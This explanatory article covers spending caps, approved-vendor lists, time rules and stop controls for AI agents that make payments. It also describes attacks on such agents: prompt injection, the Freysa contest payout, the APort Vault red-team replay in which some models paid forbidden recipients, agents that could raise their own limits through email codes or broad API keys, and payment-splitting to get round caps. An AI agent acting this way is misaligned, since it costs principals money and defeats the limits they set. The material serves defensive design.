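# Spending caps, approved-vendor lists and time-based rules for AI agents that spend money

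## How an AI agent is given money to spend

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and operating other software. Some agents can now pay for things. In delegated spending, an agent makes payments for a person or organisation, called the principal, without needing approval for each one. The principal sets limits in advance on how much the agent may spend, whom it may pay and when, and keeps a way to stop it. The agent then chooses what to buy, from whom and when, within those limits.

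Automatic payment is much older than AI. A standing order sends the same sum to the same landlord every month, and autopay covers whatever bill a chosen company sends. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview from the law firm Fenwick, Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues write that agentic payments are new because the software makes decisions towards a goal that the user has defined. An agent asked to buy a printer can therefore choose the wrong one, and buy it from a shop the user has never heard of.

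Giving an AI agent money to spend otherwise resembles familiar arrangements in which brokers route orders for clients and asset managers trade with other people's money. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) makes this comparison, noting that the software acts but the legal principal is still a human or an institution. It is less settled who pays for a mistake. Gong also argues that such agents become more useful as the range of actions people can safely delegate to them grows. On that view, limits on an agent's spending are a large part of what makes it useful.

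### What agents buy today

Shopping is the best-known use but, so far, a poor example of delegation. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a wallet that lets agents in ChatGPT complete purchases, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to pre-approve purchases within spending limits, categories and time periods. The payments company Stripe already supports fuller delegation. It lets other firms issue cards for agents that make personal purchases, and the cardholder sets the limits, as Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains.

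Office purchasing has gone further. A business can use the same Stripe product to give each agent its own virtual card (a card number with no physical card) to buy stock for resale, cover running costs or buy what a customer's job requires. Mastercard has announced something similar. Its example, in WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, is a coffee shop that uses an AI agent for a launch advertising campaign.

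The third use has no real equivalent in human shopping. Many online services charge a program for each request it sends, such as a price lookup or a search. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, developed an open protocol called x402 for these payments, and its *FAQ* gives $0.001 a request as a typical price. Card fees make such small payments impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) quotes Stripe's standard US online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, and the fixed part alone would be 300 times the price of a $0.001 request. The x402 payments therefore use stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers try to keep their value steady, usually by tying them to an ordinary currency or to reserves. Coinbase's processing service still charges $0.001 a transaction after the first thousand each month, as much as the cheapest requests cost.

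The scale of this activity is hard to measure. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) says there have "reportedly" been over 150 million x402 transactions. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other signed transfer of its type. A count taken from the chain therefore gives only an upper bound. On the card side, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, spoke of "early days" on the company's third-quarter earnings call. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that the numbers were growing week on week but were not yet significant.

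### Why principals set limits

The simplest reason to limit an agent's spending is that agents make mistakes. Banks and retailers worry that the customer will overspend, that the agent will buy the wrong item, or that the customer will later deny having authorised the purchase, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Visa's partnership with OpenAI. An agent that misreads a pack size may repeat the order every time stock runs low, whereas a person would notice the mistake when the first boxes arrived.

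An outsider can also manipulate the agent. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so someone can place text where the agent will read it, such as on a product page or in an invoice, to make it act against its principal's wishes. This is called prompt injection. An outsider may instead persuade the agent directly. In late 2024 the organisers of a public contest put an agent named Freysa in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to hand the money over. Contestants paid for each message they sent, the fees added to the pot, and one contestant persuaded the agent to release about $47,000. The contest was designed to invite such attempts, so it provides little evidence of how often they succeed in ordinary commerce. But it shows that an instruction not to pay is a weak safeguard when only the agent enforces it.

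The last reason is that a permission may stay valid long after the user's intent has changed, even without a mistake or an attack. Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payments firm Chargebacks911, calls this "intent drift" in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*. If a project ends or the team moves to another supplier, the agent may keep buying for the old plan, making payments that are technically authorised but no longer wanted.

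### Four kinds of rule, and an office that uses them

Principals address these risks with a few fixed rules. A spending cap limits the amount of a single payment, or the total the agent pays in a period or over the life of the permission. An approved-vendor list, or allow-list, names the only payees the agent may pay. Time-based rules restrict when the agent may pay, through operating hours (the permitted hours and days) or a validity window (the dates on which the permission starts and ends). An emergency stop immediately ends the agent's ability to pay.

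Kossmann similarly advises companies to set explicit spending limits, supplier constraints and expiry conditions, and to keep the power to revoke an agent's authority immediately. A computer can apply all these rules without understanding the purchase. This makes them predictable and easy to enforce, but they don't account for whether the company needed the item.

Take a small firm whose office manager has put an agent in charge of routine supplies. The agent has a virtual card of its own and five settings:

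- at most $200 for any one payment;
- at most $500 in a day;
- three approved vendors: an office-supplies shop, a computer dealer and a caterer;
- payments only between 09:00 and 17:00, Monday to Friday;
- one stop control, which the office manager can press at any time.

### One payment, from request to settlement

At 10:15 on a Tuesday the printer toner is running low. The agent has already spent $180 that morning, and it finds a suitable cartridge at the office-supplies shop for $140.

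The agent does not hold the firm's bank details, so it must first ask another system for a way to pay. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes the agent calling the card issuer's software to request terms such as a spending limit, permitted types of merchant and an expiry rule.

The policy check is next. Ordinary program code compares the requested payment with the principal's rules. The $140 payment is under the $200 limit, and with the morning's $180 it brings the day's total to $320, which is under the $500 daily limit. The shop is on the list, the office is open and nobody has pressed the stop button, so the payment passes all five checks. If the agent had spent $380 that morning, the same cartridge would have brought the day's total to $520, and the code would have refused the payment even if the agent had urgent reasons for it. A 2026 IMF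 note on AI agents in payments lists keeping the decision to buy separate from the power to pay as an emerging safeguard.

Once the check passes, the system releases a payment credential, which the seller uses to charge the buyer. With Stripe, this can be the number of a single-use card that stops working after the purchase, a token Stripe creates from the card for a particular seller, or a token from Visa or Mastercard that stands in for the card number. The industry has not agreed on which is best. The Paypers reported that Mastercard told analysts it does not support one-time virtual card numbers as a solution and wants tokens used throughout.

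At the checkout, the shop's payment system requests authorisation for a $140 charge from the card issuer through the card network. Stripe can forward this request to the principal's own software, giving the principal another chance to refuse. The software receives the seller's name, type of business and location, the amount, and any notes the principal attached to the card, such as an order number or the one supplier allowed for this job. Because the seller's details now come from the card system instead of the agent, a confused or manipulated agent has less room to misreport whom it is paying. By default, the software has two seconds to respond. After that, Stripe applies the card's standing rules, so a principal who relied on custom code alone would have no other controls in place.

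An approval sets $140 aside but doesn't move it. In the next step, called capture, the shop claims the final amount, often when it ships the goods. The money moves at settlement, usually within one or two days of the approval.

The final amount can differ from the approved one. A restaurant may add a tip, a supplier may charge in full for part of an order, or a business may process the wrong figure. In one example from Stripe's documentation, the card issuer authorised $75 and the merchant settled $92. The policy check had passed a $75 purchase, and the $17 difference arose after all the rules had been applied.

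Such gaps can also arise outside card payments. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), conventional checkouts tie authorisation closely to the purchase, whereas agent payments may spread authorisation, payment, settlement and delivery across different participants and times. The paper covers four new standards: x402, the Machine Payments Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed digital documents called mandates to record what the agent may buy. Clifford Chance notes that all four appeared within about a year and that each works at a different layer of the payment system.

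### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

The toner purchase was made by card, which is a pull payment. The buyer gives the seller a credential, and the seller uses it to collect the money. The final amount can change because the seller sets it, but the card system lets the buyer dispute the charge. The firm in Stripe's example has 110 days after the transaction clears to dispute the extra $17, though it may lose.

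A payer can push a bank transfer, or a payee can pull it. The automated clearing house (ACH), the older American network that moves payments in batches, carries both kinds. A company can pull money from a customer's account with the customer's permission, and the customer's bank can return a payment the customer did not authorise, within set deadlines. Newer instant services, such as the Federal Reserve's FedNow, carry only pushes. These payments arrive in seconds and are final, so the sender can ask for the money back but the recipient can refuse.

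An agent may choose the payment method itself. The Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025) describes agents that select FedNow, another real-time service or ACH based on cost, speed, liquidity or fraud risk, and then start the transfer. Anyone who sets such an agent to favour speed also makes it favour payments that cannot be reversed, perhaps without meaning to.

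Stablecoin transfers are also push payments. In an x402 purchase, the agent asks a server for some data, and the server replies with its terms and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent's wallet software signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. Coinbase says the whole transaction settles in about a second. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount, a validity window and a one-time number that prevents reuse of the authorisation. A seller with a signature for $0.01 therefore cannot collect $0.02. Where the cost depends on usage, a variant of the scheme has the buyer sign for a maximum and pay only for what the service supplied.

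The stablecoin buyer has firmer protection than the card buyer on the amount spent, but weaker protection after the payment. Coinbase describes these transfers as "irreversible once executed", so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment back. The buyer has no two-day interval before settlement in which to notice a mistake, and no card network to complain to. If the office agent paid $140 in stablecoin for the wrong toner, the manager could press the stop a minute later and prevent the next purchase, but would depend on the shop to get the $140 back.

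## Where the limits are enforced

The office manager's $200 limit only works if some software or company applies it. The manager can write it into the agent's instructions. The firm can also put a policy check between the agent and its payment tool, the software the agent calls to send money. Or the manager can register the limit where the money is held, such as with a card issuer, with a wallet provider or in a blockchain contract. These options protect the money to very different degrees, depending on who can change the rule, what information reaches the software that applies it, and what happens if the agent gets at the money another way.

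### Limits in the agent's instructions

The easiest place to set a limit is in the agent's instructions, for example "never pay more than $200." But anyone who can edit the instructions can change the limit, and outsiders can weaken it through prompt injection or persuasion without editing anything. One contestant persuaded the agent Freysa to hand over its pot of cryptocurrency while its instruction not to pay was still in place.

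Nothing forces an agent to follow written instructions, but they have two advantages. The agent has far more information about a purchase than any payment system does, including what the manager asked for and what is in the cart. An instruction can therefore set a rule that a card issuer couldn't apply, such as "don't order toner if there is a spare in the cupboard". An instruction also applies whichever card the agent uses. If the agent finds a second company card in a shared folder, the $200 instruction still covers that card.

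### A policy check in front of the payment tool

A policy check takes the final decision away from the model, because the payment tool runs only if the request passes. The check receives the amount and the recipient but not the conversation that led to the request, so arguments made in that conversation cannot change how the check applies the limits.

An agent should not be able to change its own spending rules, but many agents can edit files and run commands on the computer they work on. If the firm keeps the rules in a file on that computer, a manipulated agent may be able to raise its own limit.

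The check also covers only payments made through the payment tool. If the agent has the card number and types it into a shop's online checkout page, the check never runs.

### APort Vault: the same attacks with and without a check

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much a policy check adds to instructions alone. The attacks came from a public contest that ran from March to August 2026 with a $6,500 prize pool. Contestants chatted with a simulated bank's payment agent and tried to get it to make transfers its rules did not allow. They produced 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions.

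Uchibeke then replayed every attempted attack against 14 models from eight laboratories, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attack ran with only the contestant's last message and again with the full sequence of messages. Both forms were tested with the model alone and with a policy check in front of the transfer tool, keeping the model, its instructions and its settings the same. In total, 225,964 runs finished.

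The contest had five rule sets, or levels, and each attack stayed at the level its author had written it for. The last two columns show what the check did.

| Level | Permitted recipients | Largest payment | Requests checked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | 1,928 | 16 |
| 2 | Three | $2,500 | 683 | 106 |
| 3 | One, with a daily cap | $500 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | One, with caps and an audit code | $1,000 | 24,951 | 79 |
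| 5 | No payments allowed | None | 9,385 | 9,385 |

The useful comparison is at levels 2 to 4, where the rules allow some recipients and forbid others. With the model alone, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check in place, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. The check did not simply block everything, since 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment.

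These totals cover slightly different sets of runs, partly because two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had no full-sequence runs behind the check. Uchibeke therefore also compared 68,970 matched pairs of runs, each pair with the same model, attack and form of replay. There were 105 forbidden payments with the model alone and none behind the check. The models asked to pay about equally often, in 25,362 runs alone and 25,420 behind the check, so the check stopped forbidden payments after the models had requested them rather than making the models more cautious.

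The true failure rate can be above zero even when no failures are observed. If a failure has probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing none in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the usual upper bound at 95% confidence. Runs from the same session resemble each other, so Uchibeke counts the 790 sessions as the independent tries, which gives a bound of 3/790, or 0.38% of sessions. Treating every run as independent would have given 0.0043%, but that assumption is hard to justify.

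All 140 failures with the model alone came from 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at these levels. With failures this concentrated, a firm that tested its own agent with a few dozen attacks could easily see none and decide that instructions were enough. Instructions held in more than 99.8% of runs, but a real attacker needs only one success and can keep trying.

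The zero itself is less surprising than it looks. Code that compares a recipient with a list will refuse every name that isn't on the list, unless the code has a bug or the payment goes round it. Uchibeke accepts that the zero depends on a correct policy and on a check that payments cannot bypass. The refusals are more informative. The check received 25,640 payment requests at Levels 2 to 4 and refused 187 of them:

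- 148 named a forbidden recipient;
- 17 gave an invalid amount;
- 13 broke a limit;
- 9 lacked the required audit code.

This is good evidence that a check can enforce a list of recipients against a manipulated model. The evidence on spending caps is much weaker, since only 30 refusals concerned amounts. Level 3 had a daily cap, but only six requests reached the check there. None of the levels had operating hours, so the benchmark provides no evidence about that kind of rule.

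It also included no legitimate tasks, only requests that followed an attack, so the results cannot show how often the check would block a purchase that the principal wanted. Even in the 25,370 runs where a payment succeeded, someone was trying to manipulate the agent. Those payments passed because the money went to an approved recipient and met the other rules. Uchibeke points out that approval of the recipient does not show that the person asking was entitled to the payment.

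Uchibeke also has a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the authorisation layer under test, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. Outsiders can recount the results because Uchibeke published the runs and the scoring code, and the main result depends on which transfers the simulated bank carried out, with no judgement about what the model meant. However, the developer still chose the test. At Level 4, the engine also required a code that the published version of the company's rules does not enforce.

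The Level 5 instructions told the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call, so the level tests the check and provides little evidence about persuasion. The check refused all 9,385 requests, which came from only 4,960 runs because the models often tried again after a refusal. The simulated bank gave them only one payment tool, so every new attempt met the same check. A firm's office agent with a browser and a saved card might be able to pay in a way that the check doesn't cover.

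### Limits held with the money

A limit held by the card issuer still applies if the agent skips the firm's policy check and types the card number into an unfamiliar shop's website, because the shop has to ask the issuer for authorisation. The issuer can refuse if the amount is too high or the seller is of the wrong type. It receives the seller's details through the card system, as in the toner purchase, but usually not the contents of the cart. The agent can avoid the limit only by using another source of money, such as a different card.

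Wallet providers can do the same for stablecoins. Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, offers agent wallets with caps on each payment and on daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the principal sets none of these, a default cap of 100 USDC (about $100) a month applies. The principal can also restrict which addresses the wallet may pay. Circle rejects requests that break a rule and never exposes the shares of the wallet's signing key to the agent, so the agent cannot sign a payment on its own and send it straight to the blockchain.

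According to Circle's *Skill*, a page of instructions for agents, an agent can read its limits freely but needs a one-time code from a person to set or reset them. Circle emails the code, which is a sensible barrier as long as the agent cannot open the mailbox. Office agents often handle email, though, and an agent with access to that inbox could find the code and use it to raise its own limits.

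In Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, a program can change a wallet's rules if its API key (a password for software) has the "modify policies" permission. If a developer uses one key for everything and gives it to the agent, the agent can change its own limits. The developer can prevent this by giving the agent a key without that permission and keeping the key that has it somewhere the agent can't reach.

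Coinbase's engine checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. It rejects a request that matches none, but a principal can still write a looser policy than intended. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example with two rules for payments in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The first accepts any payment of up to 1 ether, and the second accepts payments of up to 2 ether to addresses on an approved list. This wallet will pay any address up to 1 ether at a time, and the list matters only for larger payments, even if the principal meant to allow only approved addresses.

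The checks a provider can make also depend on what the agent submits for signing. A normal transfer request shows the recipient and the amount, but software can also submit a hash, a short string computed from other data, which shows neither. Coinbase lists one hash-signing operation, for wallets that end users control, as having no criteria, so the principal can allow or reject it entirely but cannot attach a $200 limit to it. Rejecting it is safer for an agent that only needs to buy supplies.

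Providers also differ in what an agent can spend before the customer sets any rules. Wallets in Ripple's service are deposit-only until the customer creates a policy, so no payments can go out if the customer forgets. Ripple says its limits protect customers even if someone else gets their login or API credentials. Circle's default lets the agent spend about $100 a month. This is more convenient for a first trial and keeps the possible loss small, but customers may wrongly expect the wallet to start locked.

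Money can also leave a blockchain wallet through an allowance, which the wallet's owner grants to let another address take up to a stated amount of a token later. The token's own contract records and enforces this ceiling. The contract works only with addresses and amounts, and whoever can sign for the wallet can change the allowance. Circle counts the full allowance against the caps when the agent requests it, but its policies do not cancel existing allowances, which the other party can use without going through Circle's checks.

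Suppose the agent gave a data service a $400 allowance last week, and today the manager cuts the daily limit to $50. The service can still take the $400. To prevent this, the manager has to cancel the allowance as well as lower the limit.

Circle's limits also apply only to agent wallets on live networks. They do not cover money in the "local" wallets that Circle's command-line tool can list. Circle does not support the limits on test networks, so the principal cannot try them out with test money.

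### Signed limits: the Agent Payments Protocol

A wallet provider's rules normally stay with that provider, but the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limits in signed mandates that the agent carries to the companies involved in a sale. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in.

The first version of AP2, 0.1, supported only purchases that the user approved on the spot. Its plans for purchases made while the user was away included a document in which the agent could describe, in ordinary language, what the user wanted. Version 0.2 replaces this with limits that a computer can check. Anyone who defines a new type of limit must also define how to evaluate it.

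An open mandate in AP2 states limits, such as a maximum amount, a total budget, permitted payees, dates or acceptable items. A closed mandate names one specific purchase. Both exist in a checkout version, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a payment version, which covers the money and goes to the payment companies. AP2 divides the work among five roles:

| Role | What it does | What it verifies |
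|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds goods, fills the cart, presents the mandates | Nothing that the other parties rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandate to the user and produces the signed version | That the user has consented |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a token for the payment | The payment mandates, against the user's payment limits |
| Merchant | Signs the checkout and supplies the goods | The checkout mandates, against the cart and the user's limits on goods and sellers |
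| Merchant's payment processor | Processes the payment | That the token belongs to this checkout |

A card network that takes part also verifies the payment mandate, and the card issuer still approves or declines the charge as usual.

Suppose the office manager wants one toner cartridge, from the usual shop, for no more than $200. Under AP2 the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The trusted surface, perhaps a screen in the manager's wallet app, displays them, and the manager approves with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can use them.
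2. Later, with the manager away, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs a checkout for $140.
3. The agent's key signs two closed mandates. Hashes tie these to that exact checkout and to the open mandates the manager signed.
4. The credential provider compares the $140 payment with the manager's limits and returns a payment token.
5. The shop compares the cart with the limits on goods and sellers. Its processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout, and signed receipts go back to the agent and the payment companies.

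The agent cannot raise a $200 limit to $2,000 undetected, because any change to the open mandate would break its signature. Even a company that uses AI for other parts of the sale must do all the verification in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. If the company's software does not recognise a type of limit, the company must treat that limit as failed. It can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly.

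These rules follow from AP2's assumption that prompt injection cannot feasibly be prevented at present and that every language model and agent is a potential attacker. The trusted surface is therefore not allowed to use a language model to communicate with the user. A malicious product page may still lead the agent to buy poor toner, but the limits are meant to keep the loss within what the user authorized by signing.

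That makes the signing step very important. The agent drafts the mandate, so a manipulated agent could propose a limit of $2,000, which the manager might approve without reading. AP2 can prove what the manager signed, but it can't ensure that the manager read it. One company may also fill several of the five roles, or all of them. In one permitted arrangement, the agent's provider signs the mandate for the user with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. A firm that uses such a provider is trusting one company, not the several independent ones that the table suggests.

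A manipulated agent might also reuse a mandate, for example by buying two cartridges from two shops when the mandate was meant for one cartridge. AP2 forbids the agent to use the mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. It suggests keeping the signing key behind deterministic code and requires the agent's software to protect the receipts from tampering by the model. Credential providers, card networks and processors may also refuse overlapping purchases, but the specification does not require them to. Much of the protection against double buying therefore depends on how well the agent's developer has separated the model from the key.

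The mandates only help where a company asks for them. A shop that does not support them can return an error, and the sale may then go through a conventional checkout. If the office agent also has an ordinary card number, it could pay with the card there without presenting a mandate. The $200 limit would then apply only if the manager had also set it with the card issuer.

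## Spending caps

Whoever enforces the office manager's $200 limit has to compare two numbers, and most of the difficulty with spending caps is in getting those numbers right. The software has to work out how much the agent is about to spend, how much it has already spent and which earlier payments still count, and any of these can be wrong or out of date.

### Caps per payment, per period and over a lifetime

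An agent's request to pay an amount *a* passes the per-payment cap *P* when *a* ≤ *P*. The software can check this without a record of earlier payments.

For a period cap, the software adds what the agent has spent in the period (*S*) to any amounts set aside for payments still in progress (*R*). With a cap of *C*, a new payment of *a* passes when *S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *C*. A lifetime cap uses the same test, but the total never resets. Once the agent has spent the full amount, it can't spend more under that permission unless someone raises the cap.

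Each of these caps, used alone, allows losses that another would prevent. With only the $200 per-payment cap, a faulty agent that pays 50 times overnight can spend $10,000. The $500 daily cap prevents this, but alone it lets the agent spend $500 on one wrong item every day, or $15,500 in a 31-day month. A $3,000 lifetime cap limits the total loss however long the fault lasts, but alone it means the agent could spend the full $3,000 in a single payment.

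Stripe's cards can have limits per authorisation, day, week, month and year, plus an "all time" limit, according to HexDocs' *Stripe.Resources.Issuing.Card.SpendingControls.SpendingLimits*. If the principal sets no limits on a new card, it has a default limit of $500 a day, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. Stripe also limits each authorisation to $10,000, which customers can't adjust themselves.

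The $500 daily default applies only to cards with no spending limits of their own, so a manager who adds just a $200 per-payment limit may accidentally remove the default. The agent could then make any number of $200 payments.

A principal can also apply a Stripe limit to particular types of merchant. A limit of $40 a week on caterers restricts only payments to caterers, so the agent can still pay a jeweller unless another rule prevents it. When two limits cover the same payment, the stricter one applies.

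### How much an agent can spend before someone stops it

Exposure is the most the principal can lose before someone stops the agent. It depends on the size of the cap, how long the misuse lasts and how the software measures the cap's period. A fixed window resets at a set time, such as midnight. A rolling window covers the last 24 hours, so a purchase at 10:15 on Tuesday counts towards the cap until 10:15 on Wednesday.

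Suppose an attacker takes control of the office agent at 18:00 on Friday, and nobody notices until 06:00 on Monday, 60 hours later. The agent has a cap of $500 a day and has spent nothing in the previous 24 hours. Assume also that the manager has set no operating hours, which would have blocked every payment in that stretch. The attacker's best plan under each kind of window looks like this:

| Window | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Monday | Total |
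|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, resets at midnight | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Rolling, last 24 hours | $500 at 18:00 | $500 at 18:00 | $500 at 18:00 | Nothing before 18:00 | $1,500 |

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *C* be the cap, *T* the length of the period and *D* the length of the misuse.

With fixed windows, the attacker can spend *C* in every period that the misuse touches. Misuse that starts exactly at a reset touches *D*/*T* periods, rounded up. Misuse that starts partway through a period can touch one more. The exposure is therefore at most:

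(*D*/*T* rounded up, plus 1) × *C*

In the example, *D*/*T* is 60/24, or 2.5. Rounding up gives 3, and adding 1 gives 4 periods of $500.

With a rolling window, no stretch of length *T* can contain more than *C* of spending, wherever it starts. Divide the misuse into consecutive stretches of length *T*, beginning with the first payment. There are *D*/*T* full stretches, rounded down, and then a remainder that is shorter than *T* and can hold at most one more *C*. The exposure is therefore at most:

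(*D*/*T* rounded down, plus 1) × *C*

This gives 2 plus 1, or 3 lots of $500.

The two formulas agree when the misuse lasts a whole number of periods. Otherwise fixed windows allow one extra *C*, which matters most when the misuse is short. An attacker who controls the agent for two minutes around midnight can spend $500 just before the reset and $500 just after it. A rolling window would limit the same attacker to $500.

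A principal can also use the formulas in reverse to choose a cap. If the firm can accept losing $1,000 over an unattended weekend of 60 hours, it should set a daily cap of $250 with fixed windows, or about $333 with a rolling window.

A weekly cap helps, but again the reset time matters. Suppose the manager keeps the $500 daily cap with fixed windows and adds a weekly cap of $1,200 that resets at midnight on Sunday. The attacker can spend $1,200 by then and another $500 early on Monday, or $1,700 in all. If the weekly cap covers the last seven days instead, the total stays at $1,200.

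Rolling windows have drawbacks too. The software has to store the time of every payment, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total. A rolling window can also block routine payments. If a subscription charges the card on 1 February and 1 March, the payments are only 28 or 29 days apart, so both fall within one 30-day window. A cap with room for only one of them would block the second.

Providers reset daily limits at different times. Stripe's date-based limits use fixed windows that start at midnight UTC. In Los Angeles that is 4 p.m. in winter, an hour before the office in the example would close. An agent there could spend $500 before 4 p.m. and another $500 in the next hour without breaking a $500 daily cap or paying outside office hours. Emburse, a corporate-card provider, resets daily limits for US accounts at midnight Pacific time, according to its *Spending Restrictions*,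 so an office in New York would get its new allowance at 3 a.m. A manager setting a daily cap should check when the provider resets it.

### Two payments at the same moment

The formulas assume that the software always knows how much the agent has spent. That can fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent $350 of its $500 for the day, then orders a $150 lamp and $150 of paper at the same moment:

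1. The software reads the day's total for the lamp request and finds $350.
2. Before it has recorded the lamp, it reads the total for the paper request and again finds $350.
3. It adds $150 for the lamp, gets $500 and approves the payment.
4. It adds $150 for the paper, also gets $500 and approves that payment too.

The agent has spent $650. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which step finishes first. Ten such requests at once would take the total to $1,850. A person rarely places ten orders within a second, but a program easily can, for example when it retries a slow website.

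The software can solve this problem by reserving $150 as soon as it approves the lamp. The total for the paper request is then $350 spent, plus $150 reserved, plus $150 requested, or $650, so the software refuses the request. The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step, because otherwise the second request can still come in between them.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system for agents with cryptocurrency wallets. The system checks the budget and reserves the money without processing any other request in between. The reservation becomes a permanent deduction as soon as the system returns a signed payment to the agent. The system cancels the reservation only if the signing fails, because an agent that holds a signed payment could still send it to the blockchain.

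The protection depends on the agent having no other way to sign payments, which Wang states as an assumption. The paper contains an evaluation plan but no results, so it is more useful for designing a cap than for judging how well one works.

Card systems also have delays. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis" and warns that the total can lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that places several orders in that time might get them all approved against an old total. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping its own total, including reserved amounts, in the software that receives Stripe's authorisation requests. That software would need to answer within the two seconds Stripe allows by default.

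### APEX: a small test of a daily cap

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested caps of $10 a request and $100 a day on a data service that charged $10 a request. The server required payment before it sent the data, much as in x402, but the payments imitated UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, and no real money moved.

The researchers ran six scenarios, each in two trials. One set of runs required payment without caps, another required payment with caps, and a third provided the data free as a baseline for speed. The spending figures below match a single trial, while the counts of requests and successes cover both.

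| Scenario | Requests | Successes with caps | Spending without caps | Spending with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 40 | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 30 | 20 | $150 | $100 |
| Reused payment token | 20 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| Invalid payment token | 20 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Token used before it expires | 10 | 10 | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment request | 10 | 10 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | 130 | 60 | $550 | $400 |

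The caps cut spending from $550 to $400 (27.3%). All of the saving came from the first two scenarios, and its size depended on how many requests the researchers chose to send. In each normal trial, the agent made 20 requests worth $200, and the daily cap stopped it at $100. If it had made 40 requests, the cap would have saved $300 instead of $100, so another firm can't use the 27.3% figure to estimate how much a cap would save it.

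The normal scenario also shows that a cap set too low can block useful requests. The requests in this scenario represented ordinary use, but half of them failed because the agent ran out of budget after the tenth, and the cap did not distinguish useful requests from wasteful ones.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 52.8% for legitimate requests. That figure averages the success rates of six scenarios, weighted equally, and wrongly includes two attack scenarios, where a success would have meant that security failed. Without the attacks, 60 of 90 individual requests succeeded, or about 67%. The spending caps also can't be credited with stopping the attacks, because the server checks payment tokens separately and rejected all 40 attempts in the runs without caps too.

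Uddin and colleagues present a proof that spending can never exceed the budget. The proof assumes that the system checks the budget before it completes each payment. That check is not quite enough, because two requests could both pass it before either payment completes. The system's daily total counts only completed payments and reserves nothing for payments in progress. The system does lock its database when a payment changes state, which reduces the risk on a single server. Uddin and colleagues did not test many requests competing for the same budget, which they list as a limitation.

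### Splitting one purchase into several payments

Even with an accurate running total, spending caps can allow a purchase that the principal meant to forbid. Suppose the office agent wants a $550 monitor, which exceeds both the $200 payment cap and the $500 daily cap. The dealer agrees to take two payments of $200 on Tuesday and one of $150 on Wednesday. Every payment passes because none exceeds $200 and the daily totals are only $400 and $150.

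The manager probably thought of $200 as the most the agent could spend on one thing. But the software can only check each payment against the limit, and can't detect that three payments were for the same monitor. An agent might split a payment even when it isn't under attack. If it is trying to buy a monitor and an error message gives the limit as $200, splitting the payment is an obvious next step. Some orders also split naturally, such as when a shop charges for each delivery separately.

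One response is to limit the number of payments as well as their size. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, from an American bank that supports card programmes, describes a limit that cardholders can set on the number of transactions. A limit of two payments a day would still allow the monitor purchase, since the agent made two payments on Tuesday and one on Wednesday. A limit of one a day would spread the purchase over three days, giving the manager more time to notice, but it would also stop the agent from buying toner and lunch on the same day.

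A cap on the total paid to each vendor over a longer period works better here. If the cap is $400 a week per vendor, the software allows the first two payments and refuses the third. But by then the firm has already paid $400 towards a monitor it can't finish paying for, and has to ask the dealer for the money back. Such caps also restrict honest repeat orders from a regular supplier.

The rule can be more precise if the software has details of the goods. An AP2 checkout mandate can list the items and quantities the agent may buy, all of which must appear in one checkout. AP2's designers leave support for several orders to a later extension, which would have to prevent duplicates. If the manager approves a printer and two cartridges, the agent can't buy the printer from one shop and the cartridges from another under that mandate, even if that would be cheaper. The single-checkout requirement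 prevents some splitting but also blocks some sensible purchases.

### Several agents, cards and currencies

A cap also fails if the software doesn't add up all of the same principal's spending. Suppose the firm adds two more agents and gives each a card with its own $500 daily cap. The firm's real limit is now $1,500 a day. If the attacker controls all three agents, the exposure over the 60-hour weekend with fixed windows rises from $2,000 to $6,000.

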